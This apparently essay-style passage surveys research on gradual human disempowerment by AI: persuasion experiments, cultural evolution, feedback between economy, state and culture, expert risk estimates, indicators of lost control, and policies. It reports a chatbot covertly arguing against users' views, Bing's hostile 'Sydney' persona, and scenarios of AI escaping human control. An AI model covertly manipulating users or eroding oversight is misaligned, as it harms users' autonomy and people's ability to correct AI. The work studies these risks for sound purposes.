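The people in those experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone who might try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

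The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert persuasion group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points.

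Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's provider, because users in this group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues caution that they tested only one issue and deliberately kept the chatbot's arguments brief. A company that trained its model to persuade might persuade users more effectively, but it would also be easier to catch.

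In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people sought it out. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI had not replaced human friends for most of them.

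If AI companions replaced human friends, people would lose a small, personal kind of leverage. Friends usually need each other's company and help, which gives each a reason to treat the other well. A business that sells AI companions needs its customers' money or attention, but it can keep getting either without doing its customers much good.

### From individuals to societies

AI's effect on a society depends partly on whether these individual effects push people in the same direction. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. It pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions, so much of the effect on overall support would cancel out. A company that pushed everyone the same way could have a larger effect on an election, even if its effect on each person were no larger.

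The experiment also couldn't detect changes that affected both groups, because the comparison group used the same chatbot without the hidden instructions. If using any chatbot makes people argue less with their neighbours, comparing the two groups wouldn't show it.

Average rates can also mislead because some people's judgement matters more than others'. A country could cope if most citizens stopped checking benefit calculations, as long as enough lawyers, journalists and judges could still check them. If those few stopped too, the country would be in trouble, but the average would barely change.

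Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the individual disempowerment they measured. For example, a voter could understand the world accurately and act on her own values, yet have no way to influence a government that doesn't need her.

### Why harmful ideas needed healthy people

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on the theory of cultural evolution. People copy songs, recipes, customs and beliefs from one another, and whatever they copy most becomes common. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long soaked maize in limewater, which releases a vitamin that prevents pellagra. Communities that kept the custom were healthier, whether or not they knew why, so they had more people to pass it on. Many Europeans who later adopted maize without the custom got the disease.

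Harmful ideas spread too, but until now they have needed living people to repeat them. The Shakers, an American religious community, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century but forbade sex, so they depended on converts and orphans, and only a handful remain. This limit has always been weak. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, despite the terrible harm, because it improved the girls' chances of marriage.

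AI could further weaken the limit on how far a belief can spread while harming its followers. Suppose a belief is so harmful that a tenth of its followers die or abandon it each year, while the followers recruit only half as many new ones. The group shrinks by 5% a year until it disappears. But if AI systems recruit another 1,000 people a year, the group settles at 20,000 followers, and the belief survives despite the harm it does to them.

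Kulveit and colleagues think AI would also speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to learn which new ideas and products are dangerous. They give an early example of culture that spread partly through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people still had a large say in what happened. They did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, and developers trained their models to avoid the behaviour.

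In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) distinguishes three roles people could lose: producing culture, selecting what others see, and discussing and developing values with one another. AI has advanced furthest in producing culture. The music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

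Human music's lead among listeners is less secure than these figures suggest. Streams include decades of older songs, whereas uploads are new, so any new music starts with a small share of listening. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. A service that earned more from AI music might recommend it heavily. The figures show that producing most new music doesn't guarantee listeners, at least when the service favours human musicians.

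Human culture could also flourish and still lose influence, which would be relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists can now reach more people and combine traditional methods with new technology, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, machines would produce a culture that people couldn't understand or that harmed them, and people would have no practical way to change it.

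### Would people with money still shape culture?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people will keep their cultural power if they keep most of the money, because machines may produce nearly everything but will have to produce what people want. Some people will fall for addictive or harmful products, as they do now, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. An ideology that called on its followers to die would struggle to attract people, even if it no longer needed healthy followers.

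The history of smoking partly supports this. Cigarettes were addictive, heavily advertised and fashionable, yet smoking in rich countries fell sharply once people understood the harm. But this took decades, and it depended on doctors and researchers who didn't work for tobacco companies. People would find it harder to correct a mistake if the products changed every month and the same companies supplied the health advice.

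Kulveit replied that Davidson treats people's wants as fixed when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what customers ask for. His example was anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan that often influence right-wing discussion on US Twitter. The people who run them have very little money, but he thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, so people will still control this influence. Another participant replied that owners already publish clickbait because it pays, and that shareholders in an AI company would have the same incentive.

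Sahoo extends Kulveit's point, arguing that cultural disempowerment keeps people from noticing it. People notice when they lose a job, but if culture changes what they want, they may feel no loss. This is a real difficulty, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because contentment could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the change is complete. People sometimes resent what they consume, as many smokers and heavy users of social media do. The change can't be entirely hidden while people still remember wanting something else or know others who live differently.

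One participant in the same discussion suggested that people might need very few resources to defend their culture. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, whose ideas threatened it, partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. Advanced AI would make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if groups that favoured people paid for only 1% of content and their opponents paid for the other 99%, both sides might produce work that was almost as engaging as possible. People could then choose the side they found more appealing.

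This is a good reply to the fear that machines will win by volume alone, and Deezer's low share of AI streams fits it. But it works only if people can find the 1%, which depends on who controls the recommendations. It also assumes that people will prefer what is good for them when both sides are equally entertaining. The ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because users were more likely than average to approve of conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

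## How losses reinforce each other and whether people would stop them

A government could require music and news services to recommend more work by people. That might mean siding with voters who provide little of its revenue against companies that provide most of it and whose services influence what those voters think. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture affect one another in this way, so a loss of human influence in one makes losses in the others more likely. If they are right, several moderate losses could grow into a permanent one unless people resist early enough.

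### Why checks and balances might fail

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between social systems can spread harm as easily as they let a healthy system correct a failing one. States regulate companies, and public opinion restrains states, but tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Cultural movements have promoted legal discrimination, and governments have used their control of information to justify seizing property. AI might be better than people at finding ways to exploit these links.

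Using one system to repair another can also make people more dependent on the system doing the repair. If people lose their wages and the state taxes AI companies to support them, the state gains leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. If they ask the state to protect human culture, officials gain more say over what everyone reads and watches. Giving voters more power over those officials would help, but policy would then depend more on voters' beliefs, which AI may also influence. This is a good reason to make governments more accountable before people come to depend on them, rather than to leave people without an income.

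The same incentives act on the economy, the state and culture. AI companies can protect their profits by opposing regulation, states develop AI to keep up with rivals, and some people with AI partners want to reduce the stigma of those relationships. These groups don't need a common plan, but together they make it less likely that one system will keep working well enough to correct the others. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of failing people. The chance that all three fail is 0.8% if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they have a single cause.

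*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, raises a similar concern about the institutions that are supposed to manage AI. The experts gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. But competition gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules, so both could become less effective at the same time.

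### From automation to lobbying and back

Suppose the law requires a person to review every insurance claim before an insurer rejects it. Insurers automate the rest of their work and save $500 million a year. They spend $20 million on lobbying and advertisements that blame human reviewers for delays. Parliament limits the rule to claims above $50,000, so the insurers dismiss most of their reviewers and save another $300 million. The reviewers' union loses most of its members and can no longer afford to fight the next change. When the insurers ask parliament to abolish the rule, few people can still explain which mistakes the reviewers used to catch.

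The AI industry already spends heavily on politics. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. But lobbyists often fail, and weaker rules don't always lead to more automation, so how strongly the losses reinforce each other depends on how much each one adds to the next.

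A simple model illustrates this. Let people's influence over society be 100 points, and suppose automation directly removes 10 of them. If every loss leads to another that is *g* times as large, the total loss is

10 + 10*g* + 10*g*² + … = 10 / (1 − *g*).

| *g* | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit short of total loss |

Losses reinforce each other whenever *g* is above zero, but in this example people lose everything only if *g* reaches 0.9. The same increase in *g* adds more to the total loss when *g* is already high. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 5 points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 50. Nobody has measured *g*, and it probably varies between countries and over time.

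Public resistance lowers *g*. If *g* would otherwise be 0.9 and opponents prevent half of each further loss, it falls to 0.45, and the total loss falls from 100 points to about 18. However, people who have already lost leverage may prevent less, so *g* could rise as the process continues. Resistance would then help most early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

### Could the systems reinforce each other for good?

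In the discussion of his notes on gradual disempowerment, Davidson asked why systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep each other doing so. For example, prosperous citizens can pay for independent newspapers, which expose corrupt officials, and honest officials help to keep the country prosperous. Gains also compound in the model, so if people initially gained 10 points of influence and *g* were 0.5, their total gain would be 20.

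This is a strong objection to treating feedback as a cause of disempowerment in its own right. Feedback amplifies a change but doesn't determine its direction. The argument still needs something that consistently reduces human influence, which in Kulveit and colleagues' account is AI replacing people.

Krueger argued that the economy and culture can be closely linked and still go wrong together. He worries less that people will fail to get a basic income than that society will come to believe it should hand power to AI as fast as possible. In reply, Davidson agreed that economic competition could spread this belief, but he thought the danger came more from pressure to hand power to misaligned AI than from the interaction of the three systems.

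In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also argues that people can deal with the problems as they emerge. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but gradual disempowerment would give people years to study it, with powerful AI to help them. This argument seems right for harms that are easy to see. If people were going hungry in a booming economy, politicians could win votes by promising to feed them. The argument is less reassuring about the loss of leverage, because people may have less power to act by the time the evidence is clear.

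Leaders might also see the problem but fail to agree on a solution. Krueger points out that cooperation usually creates a bargaining problem, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Suppose two governments would gain 100 units of benefit between them by slowing down together. One proposes an equal split, but the other is ahead in AI and demands 70. Both would prefer either deal to none, yet each may keep racing to strengthen its position while they argue. Krueger says agreement could also fail because some leaders may knowingly give up long-term control for power now, which forces their rivals to compete on the same terms.

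Davidson gave a further reason why coordination might be hard when he tried to make the best case against his own view. One country's AI might need to inspect a rival's code and training data to confirm that the rival's AI would keep a promise. The rival would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. Davidson found the overall case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks power will probably be concentrated among few enough people to make coordination easier.

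### Protest and other correcting forces

Jedlička argued in August 2026 that gradual scenarios include feedback that increases risks but omit feedback that would limit them, which in the model is anything that lowers *g*. He emphasises that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs might restrict it before it can.

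Jedlička calls a large shift of this kind a "social singularity", in which the expectation of transformative AI becomes powerful enough to redirect or even stop its development. If enough people expected disempowerment, they could therefore prevent it. He also expects outcomes to differ by region, because the European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. This weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global, unless competition forces every country to follow the least cautious one.

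But resistance doesn't always lower *g*. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to defend those companies, and he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades. For example, a riot might persuade a government to buy an automated police force, making further riots impossible.

### Why people who lose out may not unite

Park and Tegmark, whose 2023 model includes the condition for unity given earlier, also calculated how much division could hurt a movement that wants AI to assist people and not replace them. In the model, two sides fight a series of battles, each between one part of each side. Every result moves the front line by one part until one side has none left. Splitting into more parts makes each of them weaker. If the movement has *m* parts and its opponents have *n* parts and *s* times its total strength, its chance of winning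 is

*q* = (1 − *k*^*m*) / (1 − *k*^(*m* + *n*)), where *k* = *sm*/*n*.

When *k* is 1, the chance is *m* / (*m* + *n*). If the opponents are twice as strong and have two parts, a united movement wins one time in three, a movement in two parts one time in five, and a movement in four parts about one time in 16.

Impatience is one reason people may still refuse to unite. Suppose a translator whose job is safe for now would gain $5,000 a year from victory, and uniting two groups would raise the chance of winning from 20% to 33%. If she discounts the future at a rate of 0.05 a year, helping to unite them is worth up to about $13,000 to her. At a rate of 0.5, it is worth only about $1,000.

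She may also believe that she will gain from being replaced. Someone who expects the movement to win anyway sees no point in joining it, just like someone who thinks the cause is hopeless.

Companies can encourage such divisions. Park and Tegmark give the example of Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity created by the packaging industry and its associates. The charity ran advertisements telling individuals to stop littering, which split environmentalists who wanted to clean up immediately from those who wanted companies to use less wasteful packaging. Park and Tegmark also collect statements by AI leaders that could make people complacent or defeatist, but acknowledge that these don't prove an intention to divide anyone.

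The model assumes that groups unite only if every member agrees. This makes unity look harder than it is, because a real movement can go ahead without some of its potential members. But it also omits a common obstacle to unity, which is that people leave the work to others. Nobody can do that when everyone's agreement is necessary, but in a movement of a million people, each person can reasonably think that one more member will make no difference.

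### Resistance so far

People are already resisting AI in some of the ways Jedlička describes, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and union action. The most successful example was the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. After almost five months, the writers won an agreement that studios could not require them to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. The studios still needed the writers, so the strike is good evidence of what people can achieve while they have leverage, but it is of little help in predicting what they could do without it.

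Public concern about AI is widespread, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But worried people don't necessarily join a union or change their vote, and those who fear losing a job may support quite different laws from those who fear deepfakes. Jedlička thinks that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, though they could grow quickly if they combined with other grievances.

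### How likely people think disempowerment is

Several people who study the subject have published probabilities, but for very different events.

Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, estimated an 85% chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI. This included a 35% chance of extinction after losing control of one of the first AGI systems. The other 50% was for a slower process where people gradually cede control to AI and then die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. Critch later confirmed that the two don't overlap, so the estimate implies that if humanity survived the first, it would have about a 77% chance (50 out of the remaining 65) of dying out from the second.

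His figure is high partly because he expects 1% to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines and to gain power by helping it along. Based on his personal impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, rather than a survey, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, already feel this way. One commenter replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder task would be to convince them that the danger was real and get them to agree on a response.

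| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Extinction after people gradually cede control | By 2050 | 50% |
| Duvenaud | Destruction of much of what humanity values | By 2100 | 70–80% |
| Davidson | Everyone loses power although AI alignment is solved | None given | A tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from the concentration of power | 2025–2030 | 18%, or 11% with practical countermeasures |

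Duvenaud's estimate, from the August 2025 interview with Wiblin, covers "doom" in general, not just gradual disempowerment. Davidson gives only a ratio, in which disempowerment of everyone is a tenth as likely as the outcomes he compares it with. Someone who gave those outcomes a 20% chance would therefore give disempowerment of everyone a 2% chance.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 risks over the following five years. Assuming practical countermeasures, they gave only five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", the category closest to gradual disempowerment, was not among the five, but they gave it at least a 5% chance, as they did every risk in the survey.

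These percentages look high partly because the experts defined a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or an equally serious harm to rights or democracy. A society could recover from many such events. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

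The forecasters also differ. The Delphi experts knew the subject but had no proven record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. Critch and Duvenaud chose to work on this problem, and people who think it unlikely have little reason to do so. Critch also asks readers to treat his 85% as a forecast they can change. If it persuaded enough of them to act, humanity might survive, but its survival would not show whether 85% had been too high.

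## Early indicators of declining human influence

Nobody can check a forecast like Critch's before 2050 unless people first agree on which changes to expect before then. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a list of things to measure, and as of 2026, data exist for some of them. These data mostly show how much AI does and provide little evidence of whether people could still change what it does.

### Why ordinary statistics could miss the change

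A country's statistics could improve every year while its people lost influence over its future. Kulveit and colleagues note that we often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a whole society serves its people.

The number of tasks people delegate is a poor measure of how much control they have lost. Someone who hands a tax return to an accountant delegates dozens of decisions, but can still question the figures or choose another accountant next year. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that definition, a society could stay in control after delegating most of its work, or lose control of the decisions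 that matter most even if it delegates very little.

### AI's share of output

National accounts divide income between labour and capital. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from both. Statistical agencies could estimate this share from company accounts and AI providers' sales, but no major agency appears to publish such an estimate.

Anyone measuring AI's share of economic activity would first have to decide what to count. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 for a contract that AI drafts for $5, and a junior lawyer would have charged $600 for the same draft. AI's share of the contract is 0.5% if measured by what the firm paid for the draft, and 60% if measured by the cost of the human work it replaced. The first figure is easier to collect, but it could fall even as AI does more, because AI keeps getting cheaper. Similarly, the world has at least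 a trillion times as many transistors as it once did, but Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that computing's share of the economy has fallen.

An investment boom could cause a false alarm. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, information-processing equipment has only recently regained the share of US business equipment that it had in the early 2000s. An indicator based on that share would have given a warning during the dot-com boom, when computers made very few of the decisions in most companies.

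### Can capital reproduce itself?

Trammell proposes checking whether machines can produce more machines without any human work. A factory with no workers fails this test if people make its parts or robots, so the measure has to cover the whole supply chain.

Suppose a phone sells for $100. The manufacturer pays $40 to the owners of its buildings and machines, $20 to its workers and $40 for parts. If the parts supplier's income is split equally between capital and labour, capital receives another $20, which makes its share of the phone 60%. Economists call this the network-adjusted capital share. For industry *i* it is

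*s*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ,

where *k*ᵢ is the part of each dollar of sales that goes directly to capital, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the part that the industry spends on inputs from industry *j*. If the share reaches 100%, nobody's labour is needed anywhere in the chain.

Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that the share for US computers and electronics was about 50% and very stable, and that in this sense "nothing has yet been completely automated". On 1 July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker that Trammell helped develop showed the electronics share as flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak earlier this century.

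The tracker covers 12 indicators of an economic transformation driven by AI. For each, the researchers fit a model to data up to 2019 and simulate later values, assuming the trend had stopped in 2010. They call a recent value strong evidence if it is above 95% of the simulations, and mild evidence if it is above 80% but not 95%. In July, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both began rising long before generative AI, and the method deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence, so they show little about AI's own effect.

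The self-replication test could show that machines can expand their part of the economy without human help, even when the labour share, the usual measure of workers' position, remains high. This could happen if people spent most of their money on human performers.

Capital's share of income can also be a misleading indicator because it includes profits. A chip company that raises its prices during a shortage raises the share without replacing any workers. The share also doesn't measure how replaceable the remaining workers are. A few engineers who receive 1% of an industry's income could have great leverage if nobody else could keep its factories running. If machines could do the same work for the same price, even workers who receive 50% of the income could have very little.

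### Spending and corporate decisions

Unsupervised AI spending would include every payment an AI system made without a person's approval. Banks, card networks and AI companies each hold some of the data, but a payment record may not show whether a person or an AI agent decided to pay. Troy Mann of the financial technology company FIS raises this problem in PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), asking who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

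The closest thing to a time series on payments by AI agents counts the tools available rather than the money spent. *How are AI Agents used?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute with the Bank of England, examined 177,436 publicly released tools for AI agents. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Tools that act on the outside world, for example by running code or controlling a browser, grew from 24% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. However, many of the payment servers may handle very little money. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, saw people adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

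Measuring total spending without human supervision could give a false alarm by including algorithmic trades and automatic electricity payments, which have existed for years. It would also leave out purchases by a shopper who presses "pay" on whatever an AI assistant recommends.

Major corporate decisions are harder still to count. Companies seldom disclose how they chose a takeover target or a factory to close, and no public data series appears to exist. Researchers could adapt the method used in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but 20% of the decisions about how to build it.

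In a company, this division could hide the most important choice. If a board decides to cut costs by 10% and AI selects the factory to close, the classifier might record a human plan that AI carried out, even though AI made the important decision for the factory's workers. Researchers would therefore have to weight decisions by their consequences and check whether managers considered the proposals they approved. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved an agent's requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

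### How much freedom users give AI agents

AI companies have the most detailed data on delegation, because they can see how customers use their agents. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why a rise in the autonomy people give AI is hard to interpret. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which may be better supervision.

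Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), even though mistakes in complex tasks are probably harder to spot.

Measured autonomy depends on the product as well as the user. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people writing a blog post with Claude typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with it in an ordinary chat or in its office-work product, but typically gave one instruction in Claude Code. A company could therefore increase measured autonomy just by moving its customers to a different product.

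*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at set points and oversee risky or irreversible actions more closely. A fall in approvals therefore doesn't indicate a loss of control if people still decide at those points. Anthropic's data could also miss a real loss of control, because they cover only its own products, come mostly from software development, and rely on AI to classify what happened. Anthropic can't always see whether a customer's staff check the results later, or whether they understand what they are checking.

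### Culture, law and security

Streaming services and social networks could count how much of their most popular content people made. Deezer publishes figures for music, but there is no comparable series for culture as a whole. Counting uploads would overstate AI's role, because Deezer's many AI tracks account for few of its streams. Counting human authors could miss AI's influence on what they make. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human artists might increasingly tailor their work to AI systems, much as some now do to recommendation algorithms. Every popular song could then have a human author and still be influenced by AI. Measures of AI's influence on users, such as the ratings by Sharma and colleagues, would cover part of this gap.

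Governments publish their laws, so researchers can easily track length, cross-references and reading difficulty. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz et al., 2020) found that US and German federal law had become much larger and more complex over about 25 years, mainly because the welfare state and the tax system had expanded. Further growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI was making law incomprehensible. Laws could also become shorter and simpler while people lost control, for example if a one-page law let a ministry's AI system work out all the details.

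Researchers could count the court rulings and ministry bills that AI drafted, and how often a judge or official changed the substance. Courts and ministries hold these records, but there seems to be no consistent public series. Counting all AI use would overstate the decline in human influence if most of that use were translation or legal research, while counting only who signs the final decisions would miss judges who sign AI drafts unread.

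Most security data are secret. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a US military programme that uses AI to organise information from many sources so that commanders can decide faster. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to measure the programme's progress. A more useful figure would be how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force, because adopting AI does not always reduce people's leverage. An army could use AI for all its paperwork and still need as many people to use force. The number would fall if clearing a square, which might take 1,000 police officers today, later took five drone operators.

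### Can people still reverse the decision?

The most direct test of effective control is whether people can still reverse a decision they have delegated, and how much time, money and disruption that would involve. The test applies to individual decisions and to the choice to delegate itself.

Suppose a benefits office employs 200 caseworkers to decide 20,000 claims a month. It then automates these decisions and keeps some caseworkers to handle appeals. Claimants get an answer in a minute instead of a month, and most are happier. Those who appeal get a human decision within two weeks, so people can still reverse individual mistakes.

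Suppose the minister wants caseworkers to decide all the claims again. Each experienced caseworker can train one new colleague in six months while still doing their usual work, and training costs $25,000 per person.

| Caseworkers left | Time until there are 200 | Claims waiting by then | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | 60,000 | $2.5 million |
| 50 | 12 months | 150,000 | $3.75 million |
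| 25 | 18 months | 255,000 | $4.4 million |

In every row, the minister has the same legal right to switch the system off. But few claimants can wait months for money they need for rent, so in practice the minister may already have lost that option when 100 caseworkers are left. The training budget would be a weak warning sign, because it rises by only 75% from the first row to the last while the queue more than quadruples.

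People can keep control without being able to return to the old method. Telephone companies couldn't easily go back to human operators, but nobody needs them to. An office that uses AI to make decisions would keep control if it could correct a faulty rule within days or switch to a competitor's system within a month, as long as its staff could tell whether the new decisions were better.

The number of times caseworkers overrule an AI system doesn't show whether they still notice its mistakes. If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong and caseworkers catch 90% of the errors in the cases they check, they overrule 0.9% of those decisions. If they later catch only 40%, they overrule 0.4%, and the system appears to have improved even though its error rate hasn't changed. Their office could test this by adding known errors to the cases, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans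 to test their screeners. It could also switch the system off in one district for a week and measure how well staff cope.

Local tests can be too reassuring. Each of 50 offices might plan to rehire former caseworkers in an emergency, but if they all use the same faulty system, they will all need the same people at once. These tests also can't show whether people would want to reverse a decision after AI had influenced their preferences.

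### Which indicators would move in time

A leading indicator changes before people lose their leverage, and a lagging one changes afterwards. The labour share could lag badly. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse. An employer may also keep paying workers it could already replace. Employment can lag even further, as it did among the handloom weavers, and legal rights may change last, if at all.

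The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators. Its closest measure to an early signal is the real interest rate, which should rise if people expect to become much richer and therefore save less. The rate gave mild evidence in July, but heavy government borrowing or other factors unrelated to AI could also raise it. The network-adjusted capital share could give the wider economy some warning if electronics were automated first, but the warning would come too late for electronics workers.

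Training and the ability to catch errors should change early. An office that stops hiring junior caseworkers still has experienced people for some years, so it has time to resume hiring. Data on agent autonomy may change even earlier, but they will produce many false alarms because much delegation is harmless. More autonomy is a stronger warning if people are also taking longer to reverse decisions and catching fewer mistakes. Nobody yet knows what level of any indicator would mark a point of no return, and few organisations measure how quickly they could take decisions back.

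| Indicator | Mechanism | Current evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of output | AI replaces paid work | No official series; proxies such as IT investment | Can fall as AI gets cheaper |
| Self-replicating capital | Production stops needing workers | About 50% in US electronics, and stable | Profits can raise it without automation |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | Managers lose effective control | No public series | Approval can be a formality |
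| Unsupervised AI spending | AI directs resources | Payment servers up from 46 to over 1,200 in a year | Counts tools, not money |
| Autonomy of AI agents | Users delegate more | Experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt more | Mostly one company and software work |
| Human share of popular content | AI replaces people in culture | Few AI streams on Deezer despite many uploads | Misses AI's influence on human authors |
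| Complexity of legislation | Citizens can't understand or contest the law | Long growth that began before generative AI | Short laws can leave the details to AI |
| AI in courts, policy and security | States need fewer officials and soldiers | Scattered or secret | Counts use, not who could refuse |
| Time and cost of reversal | People lose the ability to change outcomes | Rarely measured | Local tests miss shared shortages |

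## Policies proposed to preserve human influence

To preserve human influence, researchers and legislators have proposed taxes, public investment funds, jobs reserved for people, limits on what AI may own, new democratic procedures and a ban on the most capable systems. Four questions help to compare these policies: what leverage each would give people, who would have to enforce it, whether it would survive competition from firms or countries that refused to adopt it, and whether it would solve the problem or only move it elsewhere.

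Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect direct limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have a strong reason to get around a limit that gives up a lot of value.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing once machines can do all work. They think essentially the only way to stop that growth is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. A government could redistribute income instead, but they argue that only redistributing capital would also spread power. They would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidise small ones. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

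Owners can escape a national tax by investing elsewhere, and automation would make this easier because a factory without workers can be built almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor keeps the existing factories in both but puts all new earnings into the low-tax country. That country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years if capital earns 5% a year, or after seven months if it earns 100%.

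The tax would therefore have to be global, or nearly so. Other countries can punish a tax haven today because its economy is small, but a haven that used robots for labor might not stay small. If it starts with 5% of the world's capital and grows by 20% a year while everyone else grows by 10%, it will have more capital than the rest of the world after about 34 years.

The nearest precedent, the global minimum tax, has had mixed results. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. If a company's home country charged less, other countries could collect the difference, so a country that refused the tax would lose revenue without helping its companies. But the United States objected, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from the main parts of the scheme.

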